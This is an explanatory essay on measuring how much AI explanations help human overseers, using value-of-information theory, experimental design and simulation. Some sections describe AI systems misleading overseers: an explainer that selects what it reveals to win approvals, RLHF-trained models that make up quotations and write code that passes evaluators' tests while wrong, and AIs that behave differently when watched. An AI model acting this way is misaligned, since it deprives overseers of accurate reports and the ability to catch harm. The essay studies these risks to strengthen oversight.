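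- optimization loss = (R_B − V_after) / (V_full − V_before)

R_V is the average payoff of an ideal reader of the explanation. R_B is the calibrated score, the payoff an ideal decider could earn by seeing only the person's responses. The three losses and the recovered share add up to 100%. Wu and colleagues instead divide by the value of available information and replace omission with information loss, which compares a chart with the most informative one in the study. Information loss is 100% for the chart that shows only the expected low temperature.

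To calculate R_B, a researcher records how often each state occurs after each response and finds the best action for each response. For example, an overly cautious overseer might put the risk of harm at 20% for every clear proposal and 60% for every flagged one. Both estimates are above one in six, so the overseer rejects everything and averages 0. Only 2.7% of clear proposals are actually harmful, and a researcher who knows this could approve every proposal given a 20% estimate and average 6.2. The overseer's estimates separate the two kinds of proposal perfectly, so there is no belief loss and the whole 6.2 is optimization loss.

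The names are slightly misleading, because Wu and colleagues count false beliefs about the level of risk, like this overseer's, as optimization loss. They also include errors that arise because nobody told participants the prior.

Each loss calls for a different remedy. Omission may mean that the explanation leaves out something important or that the evidence is incomplete. If the file is worth 7, a fuller explanation could recover at most 0.8 of the missing 1.8, and the other 1.0 would require new evidence, such as another test. To reduce belief loss, the overseer needs a clearer presentation or more time, and more detail could make it worse. For optimization loss, it may be enough to tell the overseer how often clear proposals are harmful and that a proposal is worth approving if its chance of harm is below one in six.

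### Why yes-or-no decisions hide the cause

Overseers usually only approve or reject, which gives too little information to separate belief loss from optimization loss. The table shows three overseers who receive the same explanations. One misreads 20% of clear explanations as flagged and 10% of flagged ones as clear. Another reads every explanation correctly but acts erratically, approving 80% of clear proposals and 10% of flagged ones. The third is the cautious overseer.

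| Overseer | Average payoff | Calibrated score from decisions | Calibrated score from risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads some explanations | 4.14 | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Reads correctly, acts erratically | 4.14 | 4.14 | 6.2 |
| Reads correctly, is too cautious | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Judged by decisions alone, all three have only belief loss, though two of them understood every explanation. Their risk estimates reveal the difference.

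This is a general problem with two-option decisions. A researcher who sees only approvals and rejections can copy them, reverse them, or always choose the same action. The payoffs from copying and reversing have the same sum as the payoffs from always approving and always rejecting, here −2 + 0 = −2. So if copying beats both fixed policies, reversing must do worse than both. Here copying yields 4.14 and reversing yields −6.14. Whenever people beat the rational baseline, the calibrated score therefore equals their actual score, and the measured optimization loss is zero. Wu and colleagues recommend offering a wider range of responses or asking people directly for their beliefs.

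Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose another way to divide the loss for yes-or-no decisions. They separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. The researcher calculates what an ideal decider would earn if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between that and what an unrestricted ideal decider would earn is reliance loss, and the rest of the person's loss is discrimination loss.

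The original overseer approves 61.8% of proposals, while an ideal reader would approve 74%. An ideal reader limited to 61.8% would choose only clear proposals and average 5.18. The overseer therefore loses 1.02 by approving too few proposals (reliance loss) and 1.04 by approving the wrong ones (discrimination loss). Information about the AI's overall accuracy might help with reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss calls for explanations that help people tell the AI's good proposals from its bad ones, though the measure doesn't show whether people misread the explanations or ignored them.

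With any of these measures, the researcher's mistake can also be counted as the overseer's. According to the 2024 paper, people who appear to use the wrong decision rule may not have understood the payoffs, or may have pursued different ones from those the researcher assumed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by giving one piece of evidence too much weight. Suppose a proposal passes the weaker check, which leaves the risk of harm at 17.2%, just too high to approve. The AI system then explains that the proposal looks safe, based only on the result of that check. An overseer who takes this as independent confirmation will calculate a risk of 14.8% and wrongly approve the proposal.

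Economists call the mistake of treating correlated information as independent "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly, so people do better without the AI when the penalty exceeds that value.

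In their main model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown number by averaging some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. The prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, where precision is one divided by the variance. Someone who combines the two estimates as if they were independent has an expected squared error of

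1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is what the error would be if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the extra error the overlap causes. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Let τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1, so that the person's error is 0.5 without help. If the AI has a precision of 0.5 and the person already has 70% of its clues, an ideal decider could use the AI's estimate to reduce the error to about 0.486. A person who neglects the overlap ends up with an error of 0.512, which is worse than if they had never seen the estimate.

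When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps such a person. When it is larger, the AI helps only if τ_A is above (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in this example. If τ_A is above about 1.06, the AI's estimate alone is better than the assisted person's. This last result assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, since an ideal decider would always gain something from combining the estimates. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that separate new information from information the person already has. An explanation could help too, by identifying which of its reasons come from evidence the overseer has seen.

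Distrust can partly hide the problem. In the example of the repeated check, an overseer who largely dismissed the AI's explanation would still put the risk above one in six and correctly reject. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, also find that too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect in a model of yes-or-no decisions. Persuading people to trust the AI more could then make them less accurate. Kong and colleagues pair the same workers with different AI systems to estimate separately how much accuracy people lose to correlation neglect and to undertrust. Correlation neglect can be addressed by reducing the overlap in the AI's evidence, and undertrust by adjusting people's trust.

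### Not knowing how good the AI is

An overseer who reasons perfectly may still be unable to use good information if they don't know how good it is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a decision-maker who knows the quality of their own predictions and how those predictions relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. Scientists can be in this position, because it is much easier to ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments than to run them.

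If the decider knew how reliable the AI was, any new information in its predictions would be useful. Byun and Wilder ask when someone without this knowledge can be sure of doing better than they would by ignoring the AI. Their strategy is to take the part of the AI's prediction that the person's own prediction does not account for, and to adjust toward it by a cautious amount. For squared error, this guarantees an improvement only if

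γ < δ · Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the truth and φ_H is the person's prediction. δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, γ is negative and even a weakly informative AI is safe to use. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a gain is certain only when the AI is more accurate or the person less accurate.

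Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that the errors of the two had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts intended to make the models' errors differ from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, which was contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. In that case, the guaranteed strategy reduced the squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

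A guarantee is a demanding standard. An overseer willing to accept a gain on average could assign probabilities to how reliable the AI is, and would often find it worth using. But if an overseer holds back because they don't know how far to trust the AI, a clearer explanation of each proposal may not help much. A record of how its past proposals turned out would address that uncertainty more directly.

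## Measuring the overseer's improvement by experiment

The numerator of the recovered share, V_after − V_before, is the effect of an explanation on the overseer's decisions. Guo and colleagues treat it as an average treatment effect, which is what a clinical trial estimates for a drug. A researcher gives the explanation to a randomly chosen group of people and compares their average payoff with that of people who decide without it.

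### Choosing the decisions and payoffs

The researcher must know the true state of every case and keep it from the participants. Suitable cases include past cases with known outcomes, exam questions with an answer key, and computer programs with thorough tests. To study the overseer of a coding agent, a researcher could mix harmful commands into a set of ordinary ones.

Harmful cases are often rare in practice, and adding more of them to the experiment to compensate changes the participants' task. In the running example, one proposal in five is harmful, and a proposal with a "clear" explanation has a 2.7% chance of being harmful. If half the proposals in the experiment were harmful, that chance would be 10%, and participants who noticed would rightly be more suspicious than a real overseer. Reweighting the results afterward corrects the average payoffs for the mix of cases but does not undo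 the participants' extra caution.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same payoffs to reward participants and to analyze the results. Suppose participants earn a dollar for every correct decision, which makes approval the better choice whenever harm is less likely than not. Someone who estimates a 30% risk of harm will sensibly approve. If researchers then analyze the results with the payoffs of the running example, that approval averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 and counts as a serious mistake.

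### Telling participants what an ideal decider would need

Participants also need enough information to work out the best decision in principle. According to Hullman and colleagues, they need to know the possible actions and states, the scoring rule, and a way to derive a probability from the evidence. The researcher can state the prior and how the evidence relates to the state, show a set of past cases with their outcomes, or give the probability directly. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 provided enough information in at least one condition.

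Hullman and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with an imagined study in which people use an AI's delay predictions to decide whether to book flights. The participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but they don't know how common delays are or whether the confidence figure takes the particular prediction into account. Even an ideal decider could not calculate the chance of a delay from this information, so the participants have to guess what is missing, and different guesses justify different decisions. If those who also see an explanation follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, the researchers might conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though the participants' decisions may have been reasonable given their guesses.

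Some participants will skim or misunderstand even full instructions. Any test of how people use an explanation therefore also tests whether they understood the task, and a short quiz before the first case helps separate the two.

### Asking for probabilities as well as decisions

Since a yes-or-no decision hides whether the overseer misread the explanation or acted on it badly, it is useful to ask for a risk estimate too. The payment for the estimate should be a proper scoring rule, which is one that makes an honest report the best policy. With the quadratic rule, a participant who reports a probability q of harm loses (1 − q)² if the proposal is harmful and q² if it is safe. If they actually believe the probability is p, their expected loss is

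p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes the risk is 20% expects to lose 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by reporting no risk.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a payment that did not encourage participants to report their true confidence. It asked programmers how confident they were that an AI-written program was correct. A right judgment paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively. An answer of 50% always paid $2. A participant who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct therefore expects $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from answering 75%, and $2 from answering 50%. Claiming certainty in the likelier judgment has the highest expected payment whatever the participant believes. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal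 answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities.

The researcher can also convert honest risk estimates into decisions by approving every proposal with an estimated risk below one in six, then compare the resulting payoff with what the participants earned from their own decisions. The researcher can rescore the same estimates for an overseer who would lose 500 from a harmful approval, although people facing such a loss might have read more carefully.

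### Comparing people with others or with themselves

In a between-person design, each participant gets explanations for all cases or for none. Nothing learned from an explanation can then influence the unexplained cases, but differences in skill between participants add noise. In a within-person design, each participant decides some cases with an explanation and some without, which removes much of that noise. But the explanations may teach participants what to look for, so that they also do better on later cases without one, which would make the measured effect too small. Randomizing the order helps to reveal this problem, and each case should appear about equally often with and without its explanation.

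In another within-person design, participants make two decisions on the same case, one before seeing the AI's advice and one after. Guo and colleagues use this design in their 2024 paper on reliance because it records what people would have decided alone. But making a first decision can affect the second. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who committed to a first judgment came closer to the ideal overall rate of following the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. If real overseers will see the advice immediately, some participants should too. The second decision also comes after more time with the case, so a fair comparison needs a group that reconsiders without an explanation.

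Once the data are in, the researcher can fit a model such as

payoff = α + Δ · (explanation shown) + γ · (trial number) + person effect + case effect + noise

Here α is the starting average, Δ is the estimated numerator, and γ accounts for steady improvement or fatigue. Order can matter a lot, as with the coding testers who rarely refused a dangerous command when it came after 50 other requests. If participants learn the outcome of each case, they will also get better at interpreting the evidence, so both groups should receive the same feedback. The person effects are needed because 4,000 decisions by 200 people are less informative than 4,000 decisions by 4,000 different people.

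Hullman and colleagues advise simulating the experiment before running it. In the running example, the overseer who averages 4.14 has payoffs with a standard deviation of about 11, mostly because of rare losses of 50. The experiment would need about 2,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 1 over that average, even if every decision were independent.

### A high share without understanding

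The main objection to the recovered share is that an overseer can get a high share without understanding anything. Suppose an AI system gives only a verdict, which is correct for 99% of safe proposals and 99% of harmful ones. An overseer who always follows it averages 0.8 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 50 = 7.82, a share of 98%. The overseer could not say why any proposal was safe, and would approve a disastrous one just as readily if the AI called it safe.

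*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes the same point about studies that rate oversight methods by how often the human or AI judge is right. It describes a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school math problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any method that relied on a weak judge's own judgment, even though it amounts to no oversight.

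Existing studies are vulnerable to this objection. The 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues reanalyzes an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, and finds that participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever type of explanation they were given. In such a task, anything that makes people defer more will tend to raise their score. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method beats simple deference. They also reanalyzed earlier, more optimistic results and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

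### Control groups that separate trust from understanding

A researcher can test how much of the share comes from trust by adding control groups. Suppose the AI is as accurate as the stronger check, so it recommends approving 90% of safe proposals and 10% of harmful ones. Every group rejects what the AI recommends rejecting, but the groups differ in how often they approve the rest.

| What the overseer sees | Approves when the AI rightly recommends it | Approves when the AI wrongly recommends it | Average payoff | Share |
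|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | – | – | 0 | 0% |
| Recommendation only | 90% | 90% | 5.58 | 70% |
| Recommendation and meaningless explanation | 100% | 100% | 6.20 | 78% |
| Recommendation and real explanation | 95% | 30% | 6.54 | 82% |

The difference between "recommendation only" and "nothing" is the value of the advice, which accounts for most of the final 82%. Adding a meaningless explanation, such as a stock paragraph of the same length as a real one or words highlighted at random, gains another 8 percentage points. It contains no information about the case, so this gain comes from people following the AI more readily. In the hotel-review experiment, even random highlighting improved people's accuracy. The content of the real explanation adds only the last 4 points.

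On average, the real explanation looks almost useless because the AI wrongly recommends approval for only 2% of proposals. On those proposals, the explanation cuts the approval rate from 90% to 30%. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

Experimenters can also have the AI argue for the wrong answer on purpose. If the AI recommended approving every harmful proposal and the overseers responded at the rates in the table, the average payoff would be −2.52 with a recommendation only, −2.80 with a meaningless explanation and 3.84 with a real one. The last figure is probably optimistic, since it assumes deliberate deception is no harder to spot than an honest mistake.

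Several experiments have compared explanations with bare predictions in this way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding persuasive explanations written by a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and decisions took longer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but less so when the explanation contradicted itself.

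*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear exception, on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI alone answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only its predictions scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. Out of every 100 questions, the second group accepted about 53.5 of the AI's 60 correct answers and corrected 19 of its 40 mistakes, fewer than half. Deference alone can't explain their score, because accepting every AI answer would have yielded only 60%.

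### When justified trust is enough

For many decisions, an overseer needs only well-founded trust. People who carry an umbrella because of a forecast seldom understand the weather model, but they stay as dry as they would if they did. Understanding has no separate value in the theory of the value of information, so if the AI's verdicts are reliable, a high share correctly describes the value of a bare recommendation.

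Establishing that reliability is difficult, and it gets harder as the stakes rise. With a loss of 50 from a harmful approval, the overseer should follow a recommendation to approve if the risk of harm is below one in six. If the risk were one in six, the chance that 17 recommended proposals in a row would be safe is less than 5%, so a fairly short record of safe proposals is reassuring. With a loss of 500, meeting the same standard requires 152 safe proposals in a row, and with a loss of 50,000 it requires about 15,000.

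A track record is also weak evidence about proposals unlike those in it. It can mislead if the AI behaves differently when it knows someone is checking, or when it has more to gain from a harmful approval. In these situations the overseer needs some ability to catch a bad proposal from its content. An overseer can't provide an independent check by deferring to the AI, however good the AI's record is.

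### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how honest current AI systems happen to be. Their agent score difference (ASD) compares how well an AI does by arguing for the truth with how well it does by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

Here p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero and the AI gains nothing by being truthful.

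To avoid infinite values, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran their experiments with a quadratic version, which simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). We can apply it to the harmful proposals in the table. An AI that truthfully warns of harm always persuades the overseer to reject. An AI that falsely recommends approval succeeds 90% of the time without an explanation, 100% with a meaningless one and 30% with a real one. Treating these rates as the judge's probabilities gives ASDs of 0.2, 0 and 1.4, while the shares were 70%, 78% and 82%. The meaningless explanation therefore lowers the ASD even though it raises the share.

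The ASD can also be high when the share is zero, because the share measures how much decisions improve with the explainer as it is, while the ASD measures whether the explainer would do better by lying. In a small test with 100 math problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the ASD was 1.235 when the judge heard no arguments, because the judge often knew the answer and an AI would have done best to give the same one. The ASD was almost the same, 1.229, when the judge heard one argument. It was 1.37 to 1.42 with debates between two AIs, and about 0.3 when the judge could question a single AI.

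The test used models that were told to argue for a false answer, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may argue differently. The ASD is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single harmful action could cause a catastrophe.

### Explainers with aims of their own

An explainer can serve its own aims by choosing what to find out and reveal, without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge always acquits. With conclusive evidence in every case, the judge would convict 30% of the time.

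The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, the evidence then points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge is indifferent at even odds and is assumed to convict, so 60% of defendants are convicted. Although the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons perfectly, the verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence, so the investigation's recovered share is zero.

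The same can happen to the overseer. Suppose an AI system chooses how its explanations depend on the facts to maximize approvals. Its best policy is to clear every safe proposal and 80% of harmful ones. A cleared proposal then has a one-in-six chance of being harmful, just low enough for the overseer to approve it. The overseer approves 96% of all proposals and averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.16 × 50 = 0, no better than rejecting everything.

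Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a rule for gathering evidence and can't hide or alter the result. They prove that the sender can then always do as well by only recommending an action as by sending a more detailed signal. A recommendation that the overseer has good reason to follow every time can therefore recover almost all of the value of perfect information or none of it, depending on what the recommender wants.

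An overseer who can commit to a stricter standard may recover some of the value. If the AI knows that the overseer will reject anything with more than a 5% chance of harm, it can get only about 21% of harmful proposals approved, and the overseer's average rises to about 5.9, a share of 74%. The overseer must then be willing to reject proposals with a 10% chance of harm, even though approving them would be better in the moment.

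### Models trained to win approval

An AI system might learn to persuade even if nobody intends it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training steers the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test.

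Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' own judgments became worse:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
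| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one reading condition, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The trained models made up more convincing quotations, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The study had no group that judged answers without seeing an argument, so the recovered share can't be calculated from it. It compares V_after for two explainers, and V_after was lower for the one trained for approval.

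In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how typical this training was. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered. The model that assigned rewards did not see the passages at all, so the original model had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When they reran the condition based on general preferences with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but unlike the original model's, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the shortening can't fully explain the original model's decline.

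*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that such shortening is common in training software and that real evaluators often lack the time to check long documents. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two conditions, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its evaluator has enough information than of what RLHF usually does.

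*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). A share measured before RLHF may not hold afterward, so researchers need to repeat the experiment on the trained model, including cases where the model is wrong.

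## Estimating what full information would be worth

A randomized experiment measures how well people decide with and without an explanation, but nobody in the experiment has full information. Researchers therefore have to calculate V_full, either from past cases whose outcomes they know or from a model of what could happen.

### Past cases with known outcomes

If full information means knowing the true state, the researcher can calculate V_full by recording the payoff of the action that would have been best in each past case and averaging these payoffs.

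Ideal use of the available evidence is harder to estimate, because the researcher has to work out what an ideal decider would conclude from each case file. If the files take only a few forms, the researcher can do this by counting the outcomes for each form. For example, if each file contains only the result of the stronger automated check, the researcher can count how many proposals with each result were harmful. The best policy is then to approve the proposals that passed, which again gives an average of 6.2.

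Counting doesn't work when the files contain text or images, because no two files are alike. Each file is a group of one, and the proportion of harmful proposals in it is either 0% or 100%. As Guo and colleagues point out, a decider who relies on these frequencies appears to know the state of every case with certainty. In the running example, the estimate would be 8, the same as with perfect information, even if the files contained no information about safety.

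This error shrinks only slowly as the number of cases per distinct file grows. The table shows what an ideal decider would appear to earn from worthless files, where the correct figure is 0.

| Past cases per distinct file | Apparent average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.6 |

For instance, with two cases per file, both are safe 64% of the time by chance. The decider approves those pairs, rejects the others, and seems to average 6.4.

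### Grouping similar files

Guo and colleagues deal with this by coarsening the evidence, which means treating similar files as if they were the same. Each group then contains enough cases to show how often its members are harmful. Their algorithm chooses the number of groups as follows:

1. Split the past cases at random into two halves.
2. Choose a number of groups and cluster the files by similarity.
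3. Using only the first half, calculate how often the proposals in each group were harmful, and pick the best action for that group.
4. Apply these actions to both halves. Discard the grouping if the average payoff is higher on the first half by more than a small tolerance.
5. Repeat with other numbers of groups, and keep the surviving grouping with the highest average payoff over all the cases.

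Suppose the files are worthless and each one occurs twice, once in each half. The decider approves every file that was safe in the first half and so averages 8 there. In the second half, 20% of the approved proposals are harmful, and the decider averages −1.6. The algorithm discards this grouping.

An explanation computed from the file and the prediction can't give an ideal decider more information than those two already provide, and the algorithm also has to respect this limit. It therefore groups the explanations first, then divides the files separately within each combination of prediction and explanation group. Anyone who knows a file's group then also knows the prediction and the explanation group.

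Guo and colleagues mostly use a tolerance of 0.01 for payoffs between 0 and 1, which corresponds to 0.6 in the running example, where payoffs range from −50 to 10. But with 500 cases in each half, the two averages could easily differ by 0.7 by chance, so the algorithm might keep a bad grouping or discard a good one. Trying many groupings and keeping the best also favors groupings that score well by chance, so it is safer to calculate the final score on a third set of cases that wasn't used to choose the grouping.

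Guo and colleagues applied the algorithm to medical records that included chest X-rays. The decision was whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one had a payoff of 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one had a payoff of 0.5. Using the records ideally raised the expected payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from the best uninformed policy. They also tested four kinds of explanation, two that showed a similar past case and two that scored the importance of different features. An ideal decider who saw only an explanation gained much less than 0.12 from any of them, though the similar cases were more informative than the scores.

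Coarsening discards information, so the resulting ceiling tends to be too low and the share too high. People who read the original files may score above this ceiling. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants should see the coarsened evidence instead of the original files, but that would be a poor test of an overseer whose job is to read real files. For such a test, the estimate is better presented as a lower limit on the ceiling. A researcher can sometimes raise that limit by training a predictive model on some of the cases and scoring its decisions on the rest, since an ideal reader would do at least as well as the model.

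### What the files leave out

The ceiling is also too low if overseers know things that are not in the files. Their past decisions can reveal some of this knowledge. Of every 100 proposals in the running example, 26 fail the stronger check, and 8 of those are safe. Suppose the overseers know the people who requested the work, and approve 6 of these 8 safe proposals and none of the 18 harmful ones. An ideal decider who sees both the check and the overseers' decisions can approve those 6 as well, which raises the average from 6.2 to 6.8. Guo and colleagues recommend using the higher figure as the ceiling.

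This method can detect only knowledge that affects people's choices. For example, if an overseer has good reason to approve some proposals but rejects them all, the decisions reveal none of that knowledge. Adding the decisions to the evidence also divides the cases into smaller groups, so the researcher should confirm the gain on new cases.

The outcome data may also be incomplete, because an organization that blocks a proposal usually never learns whether it would have been harmful. If it calculates the rate of harm from approved proposals alone, it will probably underestimate the risk of the ones it blocked.

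### Simulating the unknowns

When there are no usable outcomes, a researcher can simulate them. The unknowns are usually facts, though the overseer's own values can be among them. The procedure for estimating the EVPI is called Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Choose a probability distribution for everything uncertain that affects the payoffs.
2. Draw a random set of values from it, many thousands of times.
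3. Calculate the payoff of every action for each draw.
4. Average each action's payoffs over all the draws. The highest of these averages is the value of deciding now.
5. Take the highest payoff in each draw and average those. This is the value of deciding with perfect information.
6. Subtract the value of deciding now from the value with perfect information.

As a formula, with N draws s₁ to s_N:

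EVPI ≈ (1/N) Σₙ maxₐ u(a, sₙ) − maxₐ (1/N) Σₙ u(a, sₙ)

In Jackson's example of a new treatment with uncertain costs and effects, 10,000 draws give an EVPI of 0.476. The example is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact EVPI is 0.480.

### Which fact to explain first

An overseer with two minutes to spare can't learn everything, so the explainer needs to know which fact matters most. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning some of the unknowns exactly while the rest stay uncertain:

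EVPPI(x) = Eₓ[maxₐ E[u(a, x, y) | x]] − maxₐ E[u(a, x, y)]

Here x is what the overseer would learn and y is everything else. An explanation that conveys information only about x can't be worth more to an ideal decider than learning x itself.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete old files from a server. There is a 40% chance that someone still uses them and, independently, a 50% chance that there is no backup. Deletion is harmful only if someone uses the files and there is no backup, so the probability of harm is 20%. With the usual payoffs of +10 and −50, the EVPI is again 8.

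If the overseer learns only whether anyone uses the files, they can safely approve the 60% of the time that nobody does. Otherwise the risk of harm is 50% and they should reject. This fact is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they learn only whether there is a backup, they can safely approve the half of the time that there is one. Otherwise the risk is 40% and they should reject, so this fact is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If an explanation has room for only one fact, it should include whether anyone uses the files.

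The two values add up to 11, but knowing both facts is worth only 8. Either fact alone is often enough to show that deletion is safe, so once the overseer knows one, the other is worth less. In *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms*, Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007) found the same effect in a comparison of two drugs. Learning how much a drug improved the quality of life of patients who responded to it was worth 46% of the EVPI for one drug and 24% for the other. Learning both was worth 57%, less than their sum of 70%.

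Facts can also be worth more together than separately. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, give an example with two random bits, where the state depends on whether the bits match. Similarly, suppose a database update is safe only if two servers run the same software version, and each server is equally likely to have the old or the new one. Knowing one server's version leaves the risk at 50%, so neither fact has any value alone. Knowing both is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An explainer that considered the facts one at a time would have no reason to mention either.

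Guo and colleagues give each fact a single score using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A fact's score is the average amount it adds over every possible order of learning the facts. In the deletion example, knowing whether anyone uses the files adds 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it scores 4.5. The backup scores 3.5, and the two scores add up to 8. In the server example, each fact scores 2.5. With many facts there are too many combinations to try, so the paper also offers a faster method that repeatedly picks whichever fact adds most to those already chosen. This gives the same ranking if facts always become less valuable as the decider learns others, but the server example doesn't meet that condition.

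The paper calculates these gains relative to what people's decisions already reflect. This is the right comparison for an explainer, because the fact that would most help someone who knows nothing may be one the overseer always checks. If the overseer already looks for a backup before every deletion, telling the overseer whether one exists adds nothing, and information about who uses the files is worth 3.

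### Nested simulation and the regression shortcut

In realistic models, EVPPI is much harder to calculate than EVPI. The standard method runs one simulation inside another. An outer loop draws values of x. For each value, an inner loop draws many values of y, averages each action's payoffs, and takes the highest average. The researcher then averages these highest averages across the values of x and subtracts the value of deciding now.

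The inner draws must take account of x. For example, if people tend to back up the files they use, backups should be more common in draws where someone uses the files. The number of calculations also grows quickly. In *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013) describe a typical health model that simulates 10,000 patients for each set of inputs. With 1,000 outer and 1,000 inner draws, the model would have to simulate 10 billion patients.

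They found a way to avoid the inner loop. The researcher needs only the draws from an ordinary EVPI simulation, which already contain a value of x and a payoff for each action. The payoff in draw n is

u(a, xₙ, yₙ) = g(a, xₙ) + error

where g(a, x) is the expected payoff of action a for someone who knows x. The error comes from the other unknowns and averages zero. Estimating g is therefore a regression problem, like fitting a curve through a cloud of points. Writing ĝ for the fitted curve, the estimate is

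EVPPI ≈ (1/N) Σₙ maxₐ ĝ(a, xₙ) − maxₐ (1/N) Σₙ ĝ(a, xₙ)

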